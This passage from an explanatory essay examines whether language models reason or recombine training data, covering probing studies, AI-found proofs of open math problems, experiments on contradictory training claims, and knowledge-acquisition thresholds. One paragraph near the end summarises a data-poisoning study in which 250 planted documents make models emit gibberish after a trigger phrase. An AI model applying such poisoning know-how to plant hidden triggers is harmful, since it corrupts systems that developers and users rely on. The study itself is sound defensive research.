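Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, examined the effects of such training more closely by teaching three small models, with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights, to play noughts and crosses. The game has only 5,478 legal positions, so they could calculate the best moves for all of them. After training, the models chose a best move in 27% to 76% of positions, depending on the model and setup. The untrained models did so in 0.4% to 8% of positions when required to answer in the same format.

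The researchers used probes to look for several kinds of information in the network before and after training, scoring each probe on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Probes for whose turn it was, how far the game had progressed and whether the position was legal already scored 1 before training. Probes for the board's symmetry and for strategic information, such as whether a player had to block, scored lower and hardly changed. Training mainly made the game's progress more prominent in the middle layers.

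The models played inconsistently, which fits this result. When the researchers rotated or reflected a board, the best model chose the corresponding move only a little more than half the time. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 44% when the prompt showed the board as a drawing in text characters instead of describing it in words. Probes could perfectly identify positions that no legal game can reach, yet the models played from those positions as usual, so a network can represent information that does not affect its choice of move.

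To find where the model chose its move, Nagar and Tan took its activity on one board and patched it into its processing of another board with a different best move. At layer 25 of 28, the model switched to the first board's best move in 66 of 100 cases, compared with 12 when the activity came from an unrelated board. The same patch at layers 13, 17 and 21 had no effect. Patching therefore changed the move outside the part of the network that training had reorganized most.

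Nagar and Tan conclude that training improved the model's use of information already in the prompt and did not produce new strategic abstractions. Their evidence supports this for the activity they measured, but they measured it at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. A model that works out a threat in its chain of thought would not need to represent the threat before it starts writing. They acknowledge this gap and say their findings do not describe the largest models.

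### How much remains unexplained

The most complete explanation in this field is of a single-layer network that performs one task, modular addition. In larger models, researchers have explained selected answers or parts of a calculation. Even for those, Lindsey and colleagues say they captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. Their method took the attention patterns as given, so it could not explain why an attention head drew on one word rather than another. Failing to find a procedure in a large model is therefore weak evidence that the model has none.

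Two leading research groups have also made it less of a priority to explain fully how these networks work. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from ambitious attempts to do so. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team used to aim mainly for a full understanding, but now concentrates more on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 18 months. Lindsey attributes the change partly to the growing need to investigate unwanted behaviour by AI systems.

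Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's newest models, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. It must therefore do more of its calculation inside the network, where researchers can explain only part of it. The most detailed trace of a commercial model's calculations described here is still from Claude 3.5 Haiku, which is two years old and could not have solved the math problems the strongest models now solve.

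## What AI proofs of open problems show

The strongest models have now solved some math problems that mathematicians had worked on for decades without success. Nobody had written down a solution, so a model cannot have memorized one. These cases therefore avoid the contamination that weakens most other tests. Whether they are also evidence against recombination depends on how the models found the proofs and how much people helped.

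### Three solved problems

In 1946, the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid gives many such pairs if we choose its scale well. On a grid of whole numbers, every inner point has 12 others at a distance of exactly 5, such as the point 3 across and 4 up. Shrinking the grid to a fifth of its size makes that distance one unit. Larger grids can be scaled to give more neighbours per point at distance one, but the number of these neighbours grows more slowly than any fixed power of n. Erdős conjectured that the same is true of every arrangement.

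In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. Alon, Bloom and seven other mathematicians checked the argument, simplified it and made it somewhat more general. Their paper, *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), reports that the model generated the proof in one shot and that people then used OpenAI's Codex to improve the presentation. *Automation Without Understanding* (2026) points out that the model was a general-purpose reasoning model, not a system designed for mathematics.

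The minimum spanning tree problem is to find the set of connections with the smallest total length that links every point in a network, such as the least cable needed to join a group of towns. *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song, November 2026) gives a method that makes no random choices and whose running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network. Computer scientists had looked for such a method for decades. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson quotes the three researchers as writing that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", namely OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Their own role was to verify, simplify and clarify the result.

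The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spread. We can estimate the number of primes up to n by treating each number x as prime with probability 1/ln x. One form of the hypothesis is that the error in this estimate is not much larger than the square root of n. For n = 1,000,000, the estimate is about 78,627 primes and the actual count is 78,498, so the error is 129, well below the square root of n, which is 1,000.

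Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof on 20 November 2026 that he had found with Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his account and dates his timeline from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a related AI result, to 16 November. Alpöge chose the approach, which combined two ideas from a simpler setting, and guided Claude to the right analogous situation. After that, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". He said he had little mastery of some of the mathematics in that last stage.

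Alpöge published the proof only as code for Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, the main library of mathematics written in Lean. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly this statement, and several separately written checkers accepted the proof.

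### New proofs from known parts

The unit distance proof is the clearest example of how much a new proof can draw on old ones. Erdős's grid comes from a simple number system, the numbers a + bi where a and b are integers. The model replaced this system with a sequence of larger and larger systems called number fields. Each number field gives a grid in many dimensions, which the proof projects onto the plane.

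Suppose, roughly, that a system of dimension f gives n = a^f points, and that each has b^f neighbours at distance one. Then

neighbours per point = b^f = n^(ln b / ln a).

If a is 1,000 and b is 2, each point has about n^0.1 neighbours. Erdős had thought that the number of neighbours could not grow as a fixed power of n. In an explicit example that Alon and colleagues worked out, the exponent is only about 6 × 10^-38, but any fixed positive exponent refutes the conjecture.

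The difficulty is to keep b above 1 as the dimension grows. Most sequences of number fields become too sparse, but in the 1960s Golod and Shafarevich had found towers of fields that do not. Other mathematicians had already used such towers to build error-correcting codes and sphere packings. Ellenberg and Venkatesh had used a counting step much like the one that produces the neighbours. According to Alon and colleagues, the new idea was to let the dimension grow without limit in this problem.

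The model therefore recombined known ideas, as mathematicians also do. Erdős applied old facts about sums of two squares to a question in geometry when he constructed his grid. But writing a proof takes more than stitching together plausible word sequences, as the stochastic parrot claim describes. Each borrowed result holds only under certain conditions, and the proof fails if one of them is not met. A model could learn from its training text that class field towers often appear near sphere packings, but it would still have to prove that they work for unit distances.

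Some AI proofs may contain less familiar material. In October 2026, OpenAI released more than 370 results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimization problems are hard to solve even approximately. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) reports the first impressions of complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for many years. She wrote that OpenAI's proof uses "a completely new bizarre code" instead of either of the two codes specialists would have expected. She had only just begun to read the paper, which was badly written, so later study may still find a known idea behind the code.

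### Counting combinations of skills

In 2023, Sanjeev Arora and Anirudh Goyal gave a general argument that a model's training text cannot contain every combination of skills the model can use. Their theory treats each piece of text as drawing on a random set of basic skills, such as using a metaphor or making an inference. They derived that larger models, because they make fewer prediction errors, should also get better at combining skills, including in ways the training text never illustrated.

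The argument works because combinations multiply so quickly. The number of ways to choose five skills from 1,000 is

(1000 × 999 × 998 × 997 × 996) / (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1),

or about 8.25 trillion. The training data of the OLMo models, about 4.6 trillion tokens, would make 46 billion passages of 100 tokens each. Even if every passage illustrated a different set of five skills, the corpus would cover less than 1% of the sets.

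Arora, Goyal and others turned this into a test called Skill-Mix. A model gets a random topic and several randomly chosen skills, and has to write a few sentences on the topic that use every skill. GPT-4 did reasonably well with five skills, which the researchers took as a sign that it was more than a stochastic parrot.

The calculation assumes that a passage illustrates only one set. A longer text that used 50 skills would contain more than two million sets of five, so the argument applies only to skills that a writer combines in a short space. The argument also works only if the test chooses skills at random, because writers use some combinations constantly and others never.

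The Skill-Mix argument also assumes that combining skills is itself difficult. But a writer can add a metaphor to a sentence about sewing and then add a logical fallacy, and neither depends much on the other. A model that had learned to insert one skill after another could produce all 8.25 trillion sets without having seen most of them. Skill-Mix therefore shows that a model has not stored all the combinations, but not that it can handle parts that constrain one another. The small DataAlchemy networks failed at this when given a new pair of operations. A proof requires handling such parts because each result has to supply what the next one depends on, so a new proof is stronger evidence than a high score on Skill-Mix.

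### Search with and without a checker

A model might also find a proof by generating a great many arguments, nearly all of them wrong, while a checker picks out the one that works. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the probability of at least one success in N attempts is

1 - (1 - p)^N.

| Chance of success per attempt | 100 attempts | 10,000 attempts | 1 million attempts |
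|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | about 100% | about 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 63% | about 100% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.01% | 1% | 63% |
| 1 in 8.25 trillion | about 0% | about 0% | 0.00001% |

With a perfect checker, a model that is right once in 10,000 attempts will almost certainly succeed if it makes enough attempts. But the last row shows why blind search would not be enough. If a proof needed one particular set of five techniques out of 1,000, a program that tried one set per second would take about 260,000 years to try them all. Search can make up for a low success rate, but the model must already propose the right ideas far more often than random guessing would.

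In his contribution to Alon and colleagues, the Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers suggests how to estimate the amount of this guidance a proof requires. He measures a proof's difficulty by the shortest series of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. Without a k-bit hint, an expert can try all 2^k possibilities instead, about a thousand for 10 bits but a trillion for 40.

Gowers thinks the hints for the unit distance problem would be fairly short. The first would be to look for a counterexample, which few people had seriously done because most experts believed the conjecture. A later one would be to try number fields of increasing dimension. Gowers could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky, though he did not say that this had happened. He was therefore relieved to learn that the model had found a counterexample rather than a proof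 of the conjecture.

A later experiment supports the view that a guided search could find the idea. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a system that ran Gemini 3.1 Pro on the same problem without internet access. The system carried partial results, objections and failed attempts from one round to the next and used them to choose new directions. Over 15 rounds it arrived at the central approach of OpenAI's proof. An approach that two models reached is unlikely to have been a one-in-a-trillion accident. However, the researchers already knew that the conjecture was false, and nobody had that reason to choose the problem before May.

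By November, models had also proved results that a single lucky example could not settle. One concerns the number of steps needed to multiply two n × n grids of numbers, which grows roughly as n^ω for the best possible method. In October, OpenAI showed that ω is at most 9/4, which requires finding only one fast method. In November, it proved that ω is exactly 9/4, which required ruling out every faster method. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, had expected any proof that ω is greater than 2 to be almost as hard as proving P ≠ NP, the most famous open problem in computer science. The model may still have found the argument by search, but Gowers's reason for relief no longer applies.

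Subbarao Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine that the best systems work partly because ordinary software guides and verifies their output, as the proof checker Lean does in Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus. But when the magazine asked OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck whether Lean had verified the unit distance proof, he replied that the model reasons as people do, and "when humans reason, we don't use Lean". If no outside program was involved, the model had to tell sound arguments from unsound ones itself, which is a large part of what mathematicians mean by reasoning. OpenAI has released only a rewritten summary of the chain of thought, so outsiders cannot count the attempts the model abandoned.

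The spanning tree proof's three human authors verified it themselves. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarizes a Quanta article reporting that most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt. Only some of the October results had Lean certificates. Lean certainly checked the finished proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but it is less clear how much Lean guided the search for that proof.

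A checker can also shape a model during post-training, which rewards answers that a program has verified. Kambhampati thinks this explains the steady progress in mathematics and programming, where a model can absorb enough examples of valid steps to imitate them without learning a general method. This plausibly explains how the models became good at proofs, but it is less convincing as a reason to deny that they reason, since students also learn to prove theorems by imitating valid steps and having a teacher correct them.

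The published proofs are selected from many problems as well as many attempts. The mathematician Daniel Litt, another contributor to Alon and colleagues, observes that the best autonomous AI mathematics has come from running models on whole lists of open problems, some of which they solve. The proofs therefore don't show how often a model succeeds on a problem chosen in advance. Success in mathematics also didn't carry over to everything else, since OpenAI's best public model scored below 1% on unfamiliar games in the same spring as the unit distance proof.

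### Human guidance and brute force

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of claims about AI, calls the Riemann result "truly, genuinely amazing" but thinks people have misread it. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) argues that current AI could not have found the proof alone, because Alpöge guided the work extensively over months. He adds that the proof depended on Lean and on Mathlib's two million lines of formal mathematics, and that fields such as medicine have nothing comparable. He compares the result to the chess computer Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 through brute force that did not generalize.

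Marcus is right that this proof doesn't show what Claude can do unaided. A mathematician who had prepared for the problem since his student days chose the direction, and that choice ruled out most of the possibilities Claude would otherwise have had to search. Marcus's objection applies much less to the unit distance and spanning tree results, whose main ideas came from models. Even in the Riemann case, Claude supplied important steps. Alpöge singles out its proposal to chain together about √X operations called theta lifts, where X is the length of the sum over primes under study. He expected other mathematicians to find this astonishing, so it probably wasn't a standard move.

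Marcus also says that the proof is 250,000 pages long and that, as far as he has heard, it has introduced no new techniques. But Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge later called that page count a joke and that the real length was 60,000 pages. Most of those pages were unnecessary. The original Lean version had about 17 million lines, according to Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. Five days after its release, Luke Sernau, Claude and colleagues at Anthropic posted a readable version of about 300,000 lines, less than 2% of the original, and a compact one of about 76,000. So the length of the first version is not evidence that the proof required brute force.

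The comparison with Deep Blue is also imperfect. A chess program can list every legal move, usually a few dozen, and examine what follows from each. Nobody can make a similar list of ideas for a proof. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) describes an argument that combines chains of theta lifts with Galois representations and bounds from Iwasawa theory, all advanced tools of modern number theory. Quanta quoted the number theorist Filippo Nuccio as saying that the proof draws on most of the field's work of the last 50 years. Recombination on that scale requires choosing among a vast number of possible connections, most of which are of no use.

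Marcus's point about verification is harder to answer. A finished mathematical proof can be checked exactly, both in training and during a search, but work in few other subjects can be. A model that reasons well about theta lifts may therefore reason less well about a contract or a diagnosis, and we cannot infer the size of any gap from the proofs.

### Whether a proof shows understanding

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede argue that a mass of formal code is not a proof in the full sense. They say that for most of history, nobody could prove a theorem without grasping the ideas that make it true. Mathematicians could share those ideas and check the argument themselves rather than take it on trust. A computer can check a formal proof that no person understands, so such a proof provides certainty without the insight mathematicians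 want.

This objection is mainly about what people gain from a proof, and it leaves open how the model found it. Someone could discover a theorem by careful reasoning and write the proof so badly that nobody else could follow it. The recent cases also differ in whether they meet De Toffoli and Duede's standard. Litt says he soon convinced himself that the unit distance solution was correct, and he found it "quite clever and natural". That proof is intelligible and shareable, whatever happened inside the model.

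Their argument does weaken the inference from a correct proof to understanding. If people could once prove theorems only by understanding them, a correct proof was good evidence of understanding, but a machine might assemble millions of valid formal steps without anything we would call a grasp of the main idea. In *Can AI truly prove anything?*, the Stanford mathematician Stepan Nesterov (2026) makes a related comparison with neural networks that play chess. They beat grandmasters, but nobody can look at their weights and explain the insight behind a move. A Lean certificate guarantees that the theorem is true, but evidence of understanding has to come from elsewhere, such as the quality of the ideas or their use in other problems.

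The title of Aaronson (2026), *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, is a joke at the expense of the 2021 phrase "stochastic parrots". Aaronson noted that several AI results without Lean certificates had been retracted but none with them, and he bet that the proof would stand. He agrees with De Toffoli and Duede that mathematicians will not be satisfied until they can explain and reconstruct the ideas for themselves, which he thinks may take years. Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems, but so far it only reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen simpler statements, without writing out their proofs. If mathematicians find ideas in the code that they can apply to other problems, it will be harder to maintain that the model merely found a long path through the rules of logic.

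Readable text released with a formal proof does not always explain the ideas in that proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, whose paper Torres summarizes, examined OpenAI's written proof about the Navier-Stokes equations for the motion of fluids and the Lean proof released with it. They found that the two did not correspond, so Lean's successful check of the formal proof did not establish that the written proof was correct.

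## Training on contradictory factual claims

In mathematics, a program can check a model's answers and reward the correct ones. Pretraining has no such check, and its training text often contradicts itself. If a model favoured the correct answer even when a wrong one was equally common in the training text, this would suggest that it does more than reproduce that text.

### Problems solved both correctly and wrongly

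Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, wrote a corpus of 5,000 mathematics problems and trained small transformers, with 3.5 to 86 million weights, on it from scratch. Each problem appears twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one, and nothing in the text, such as its style or source, indicates which solution is right. Ordinary text does contain such hints, and Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, showed that a tiny network can learn to separate true from false statements if true ones tend to appear together.

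One of the problems is to simplify 3(2x + 5) - 4x. Multiplying out the bracket gives 6x + 15, and subtracting 4x gives 2x + 15. In one version of the corpus, the wrong solutions contain random errors, such as 6x + 15 - 4x = 2x + 11. In another version, the errors are coherent, meaning they all follow from a false rule such as a(b + c) = ab + c. This rule turns 3(2x + 5) into 6x + 5, so the answer becomes 2x + 5. A model that learned the false rule could predict the wrong answer to a new problem, but no model could predict a random error.

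Krestnikov measures a model's preference by the correct answer's share of the probability:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(false)),

where the sum covers every wrong answer that the program generating the errors could have produced for that problem.

Half of the training solutions are correct, so a model that matches frequencies gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 and the wrong answers a combined 0.5. It might put all of that second 0.5 on the error it saw in training, or spread it over all the errors that could have occurred. In both cases, the correct answer's share of the probability is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5. A higher share means that the model favours the correct answer.

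With random errors, the model with 86 million weights showed a modest preference for the correct answer, giving it a share of 59.0%. The share was 59.4% in a second corpus, where each problem appeared only once, solved either correctly or incorrectly.

Pretraining rewards exact frequency matching, so this preference must come from imperfect learning. A likely reason is that a model can learn the rules behind the correct answers from many problems at once, but to give random errors their full half of the probability, it has to memorize them one by one or learn the whole range of possible errors. The share also excludes any probability the model gives to wrong answers outside the list, which could make the preference look somewhat larger than it is.

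In the corpus with both solutions to every problem, the smaller models showed no preference for correct answers. Their shares of correct answers were 18.6%, 31.6% and 44.1%, from the smallest model to the largest. These low shares could reflect weak algebra rather than a preference for falsehoods, since a model that cannot do the algebra also gives the correct answer a low probability. In a similar test, a model with 3.5 million weights scored only 64% even after training on only correct solutions.

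Krestnikov measured the 59.0% on problems from the training text. On new problems, the preference appeared clearly only in models with at least 418 million weights, which also had a newer design. The shares for these models, the largest of which had 3.08 billion weights, ranged from 54.5% to 56.8%. These results are better evidence of generalization than the 59.0%, because the models could not have memorized the solutions to new problems.

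### Why comparing two answers overstates the preference

The usual, simpler test compares the correct answer with a single wrong one and counts how often the correct answer is more probable. On this test, the model with 86 million weights gave the correct answer a higher probability in 87.4% of pairs, but a model with no preference can score just as high.

Suppose a problem has five equally likely wrong answers, and a model matches frequencies but has no information about which of them occurred in the text. It gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 and each wrong answer 0.1. The correct answer is five times as likely as any single wrong answer because the wrong answers share the remaining 0.5.

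| Measure | Frequency matching, five possible errors | Krestnikov's model, random errors |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer's share against all possible errors | 50% | 59.0% |
| Correct answer's share against the one error in the text | 83% | 77.6% |
| Pairs in which the correct answer is more probable | 100% | 87.4% |

With n equally likely errors, a model of this kind gives the correct answer n / (n + 1) of the probability in each pair. Adding more kinds of error therefore raises the score, even though the model still gives correct solutions only half of the total probability. The preference in Krestnikov's model exceeds 50% by 9 points when measured by the full share and by 37 points, about four times as much, when measured by counting pairs.

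This problem undermined the first version of Krestnikov's paper, from March 2026, which claimed that a model's preference for the truth grows with the complexity of the false system, as it should if training favours whatever the model can store most compactly. One experiment used several false rules and assigned them to problems at random. As the number of rules rose from two to ten, the proportion of pairs in which the smallest model favoured the truth rose from 79.1% to 90.1%, but the correct answer's share of the probability fell from 47.8% to 38.7%. The model could not predict which false rule would apply, so it spread its probability over more wrong answers, and each one was more often less likely than the correct answer.

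In the current version, from November 2026, Krestnikov withdraws this claim, along with the claims that models score below chance against coherent errors and that models of every size prefer the truth. The paper's title still refers to compression, but Krestnikov now treats compression as the idea that motivated the experiments, not as a mechanism they demonstrate.

The share is also useful when most solutions are wrong. Krestnikov trained models with 86 million weights on corpora that gave each problem one correct solution and one, two or four random errors.

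| Wrong solutions for each correct one | Share under frequency matching | Measured share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 56.3% |
| 2 | 33.3% | 44.9% |
| 4 | 20% | 36.1% |

The first figure is lower than 59.0% because this experiment used a less strictly selected set of problems. Even when wrong solutions outnumbered correct ones by four to one, the correct answer still had more than a third of the probability. A model can therefore give a true minority view more probability than its frequency in the training data, if the people who are wrong don't agree with one another.

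### Errors that follow a rule

The preference nearly always disappeared when the errors were coherent. With equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions, the correct answer's share was between 43.5% and 48.8% for the four original model sizes. Most of the shortfall from 50% arose because the wrong solutions were slightly shorter, and shorter texts usually have a higher probability. For solutions of equal length in the second corpus, the share was 49.3% to 49.9%. It stayed close to 50% in the models with up to 3.08 billion weights.

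The one exception was an experiment with a differently constructed false rule, where the correct answer's share was above 50% at every size (55.6% to 63.0%). The finding therefore holds for most of the coherent errors in the study, but not all. Krestnikov does not know what made this rule an exception.

Krestnikov varied the share of problems solved by the false rule to test the effect of one rule having a majority. The experiment used the smallest model, with 3.5 million weights, and a corpus in which each problem appears once. Comparing pairs is fair here because each problem has only one possible wrong answer.

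| Training problems solved by the false rule | Pairs in which the false answer is more probable |
|---|---|
| 50% | 52.8% |
| 60% | 72.2% |
| 70% | 85.3% |
| 80% | 90.4% |

The false version therefore usually wins once it is more common. The table shows which side the model tends to favour, but not whether it exaggerates the 60% majority. A model that matched frequencies exactly would give the false answer a probability of 60% on every problem, so the false answer would win 100% of the pairs. The measured figure is lower, at 72%, because a small model's probabilities vary from problem to problem.

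Another experiment tested whether random errors get a smaller share than correct answers because they are false or because the model cannot predict them. Each wrong answer to a multiplication problem was off by an amount taken from a table of ten numbers, and the last digit of one factor determined which number was used. If the table gave 6 for the digit 2, 7 × 12 would come out as 90 instead of 84. A model can learn this pattern. In models with 418 million weights or more, the correct answer's share was between 43.1% and 44.7%, compared with at least 54.5% when the errors were random. When the choice depended on two or three digits and was harder to learn, the share was just under 50%.

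The models had not switched to the false system, though. In the model with 474 million weights, the correct answer was still about twice as probable as the table's wrong answer. Much of the remaining probability went to other wrong answers, so the model had only partly learned the false pattern. Krestnikov points out that the lower share could reflect less confidence in the correct answer, because the two sets of models learned from different problems. The experiment is evidence that predictability matters, but it doesn't show that models come to prefer a falsehood they can predict.

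Old textbooks that said humans have 48 chromosomes all repeated the same wrong number, so these results suggest that a model would have trouble filtering it out. Scattered misprints of 43, 51 and 64 would have interfered much less with learning the correct number.

A model might still favour the correct answer over a coherent error if its training text also contained facts that conflicted with the error. When Krestnikov added checks linking the false rules to other kinds of mathematics, the smallest model favoured the correct answer in 70.9% of pairs, up from 47.2%. But Krestnikov did not measure the full share in this experiment, so the gain might again come from splitting the probability between several wrong answers.

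All these results come from one author's experiments on small models, and nearly all concern formal mathematics. Calculating the share requires a complete list of possible errors, which is rarely possible for ordinary text. Krestnikov did test Wikipedia paragraphs in which a given name was always replaced with the same other name. The models favoured the original paragraph in only 46% to 49% of pairs, which suggests that they don't filter out consistent errors in ordinary prose either. Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models, which are far larger and whose post-training rewards correct answers.

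### Two biographies of the same person

A model can't work out where a stranger went to university the way it can work out the answer to an algebra problem. If two texts disagree about the university, the model can only store one version or both. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) examined the internals of four models to see which happens.

Pham and colleagues wrote short Wikipedia-style biographies of 2,000 invented people. Half of them had two biographies that differed in one detail, either a university or an employer. The researchers continued pretraining GPT-2 XL, Llama 3.2 1B, OPT 2.7B and Qwen3 4B on these texts. They also trained a second copy of each model on only one biography per person. They then prompted the models to fill in the university or employer, with prompts such as "Niels Cavalli studies at University of".

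The two versions of each conflicting biography were equally common, and nothing favored either one. Each model gave the second version for roughly half of the 1,000 people with conflicting biographies.

The researchers then used the logit lens, which converts the network's activity after each layer into a prediction, as if that layer were the last. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, both copies' predictions became steadily more certain up to about layer 40. After that, predictions grew still more certain in the copy trained on one biography per person, but less certain in the copy trained on conflicting biographies, as probability moved to competing answers. In the other three models, predictions also became uncertain only in the final layers. The network therefore seems to form an answer before the conflict appears, which we would not expect if training had merged the two biographies into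 a single compromise.

To test whether both versions were still present, Pham and colleagues found the 30 attention heads that most strongly supported the version a model did not give. They multiplied the output of those heads by five and ran the model again. The table shows how often the model switched to the other version.

| Model | Invented people | Real-world facts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 96% | 78% |
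| Llama 3.2 1B | 92% | 57% |
| OPT 2.7B | 99% | 68% |
| Qwen3 4B | 84% | 48% |

For invented people, strengthening the signal for the unused version was nearly always enough to make the model switch to it. The real-world facts came from an existing set of questions, and the researchers created the conflicts by adding altered versions. Switching was harder for these facts, probably because the original pretraining text mentioned both answers in many places that nobody had controlled. Fewer of the 30 heads supported just one version, so strengthening them had a less specific effect.

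Pham and colleagues also looked for heads that settle conflicts in general. They selected the heads that mattered in at least half of the cases and replaced their activity with activity from the copy without conflicts. This changed at most 52% of the answers about invented people and 29% of those about real-world facts. They suggest that separate mechanisms retrieve each version, and that the prompt determines which one produces the stronger signal. They found no sign of a mechanism that compares the two claims and selects one, but their search was too coarse to rule it out.

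The study has other limitations. The researchers examined only attention heads in these tests, although earlier work suggests that the network's neuron blocks also store facts. The logit lens can be misleading, especially in early layers. The models learned the conflicts during a short period of extra training, so they may store these conflicts differently from contradictions that occur throughout pretraining. None of the models had more than about 4 billion weights, and larger models might handle conflicts differently.

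### Claims too rare to learn

A model may not retain both versions of a biography from an ordinary corpus, because one may be too rare for it to learn. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) shows that below a certain frequency a model learns almost none of a set of facts, even if it is trained on each one many times.

The researchers mixed invented biographies with ordinary web text. The mixing ratio is the biographies' share of the whole corpus, whereas the mixture proportion counts only the passages on a disputed question. A model with 70 million weights, trained on a corpus with biographies of 320,000 people, could complete almost none of the facts when the mixing ratio was between 10% and 25%, and it began to improve only above 30%. A model with 410 million weights and biographies of 1.28 million people scored near zero at a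 ratio of 30% and about 80% at a ratio of 40%.

Longer training hardly helped. At a ratio of 20%, the researchers trained the smaller model for 16 times as long, showing it each biography about 3,000 times in total, but its accuracy was still close to zero.

Gu and colleagues explain the threshold by comparing the model to someone packing a knapsack. A network has limited room, and training fills it with whatever lowers the average error most. If a fraction f of the model's predictions depend on a particular fact, then each unit of room spent on that fact lowers the average error by f. Room spent on web text also lowers the error, but by less and less as the model grows. If the error on web text for a model of size M is

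C + A / M^α,

where C, A and α are constants, then one more unit of room lowers it by about

αA / M^(α + 1).

An ideal learner stores the fact only if f is above this threshold. The threshold is sharp because, however long training lasts, a fact with f just below it is always a worse use of capacity than more web text.

The formula predicts that larger models can learn rarer facts. Gu and colleagues estimated α at 0.283 from their models' error on web text, so the threshold should be inversely proportional to M^1.283. In their experiments the exponent was 1.152, which is fairly close. At that exponent, a model ten times as large can learn facts about 14 times as rare. Llama 2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models showed a similar pattern on real facts, with Wikipedia page views as a proxy for how often a fact appears in text.

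The explanation also predicts that a model can learn more facts from fewer biographies. When the researchers discarded the biographies of half of the 1.28 million people, each remaining biography appeared twice as often, and the model's accuracy over the full set of facts rose from near zero to 37%. When they kept 62.5% of the people, accuracy stayed near zero because each biography was still too rare.

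The threshold applied to a procedure as well as to facts. Gu and colleagues mixed into the training text worked examples of finding the slope of a line through two points, the calculation that Ruis and colleagues had traced to documents explaining the method. Accuracy on new slope questions stayed low until the examples were common enough or the model was large enough, and then rose quickly. So a model that could learn a method may still fail to use it because its training text contained too few examples.

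Gu and colleagues did not train models on conflicting claims, but their results suggest one way a minority view could receive less than its share. Suppose that 10% of the passages on a question support the minority view. A famous question with 100,000 passages would have 10,000 supporting that view, while an obscure question with 50 passages would have only five. The model may learn both views of the famous question and neither view of the obscure one, even though the mixture proportion is the same.

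Before a model has learned a rare fact, its answers depend on more general patterns. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small models on similar invented biographies. The models first learned how common each university or birthplace was across the population. Their accuracy then stayed at the level this knowledge allows for a period roughly proportional to the number of people. They learned facts about individuals only after that. A model asked about a rarely mentioned person may therefore give an answer that is common for people in general, even if no text gives it for that person.

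Some behaviours depend more on the number of documents than on their share of the training text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that 250 planted documents made models write gibberish after a trigger phrase about equally well, whether the models had 600 million or 13 billion weights. The threshold formula partly explains this result. The larger models read proportionally more text, so the planted documents made up a smaller share of it, but larger models can also learn from a smaller share, and the two effects nearly cancel. The formula does not explain why the number of documents also mattered more than their share when Souly and colleagues halved or doubled the ordinary text for a model of fixed size.

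### How a model can outperform its sources

Even when a model has learned the frequencies of correct and wrong answers exactly, decoding can make it more accurate than the people who wrote its training text. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) showed this with chess. The researchers trained three transformers, each with 50 million weights, on the written moves of games from the website Lichess. The first learned only from players rated up to 1000, the second up to 1300 and the third up to 1500. The models never saw a board, the rules or the players' ratings.

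Each model then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three levels of strength. At a temperature close to zero, the models trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, clearly higher than any of those players. At a temperature of 1, neither model exceeded the players it had learned from.

Zhang and colleagues explain the result as a majority vote. Suppose three players each face the same three positions, and each blunders in a different one.

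| Position | Player A | Player B | Player C | Model at temperature 1 | Model with greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Blunder | Best move | Best move | Best move 67% of the time | Best move |
| 2 | Best move | Blunder | Best move | Best move 67% of the time | Best move |
| 3 | Best move | Best move | Blunder | Best move 67% of the time | Best move |

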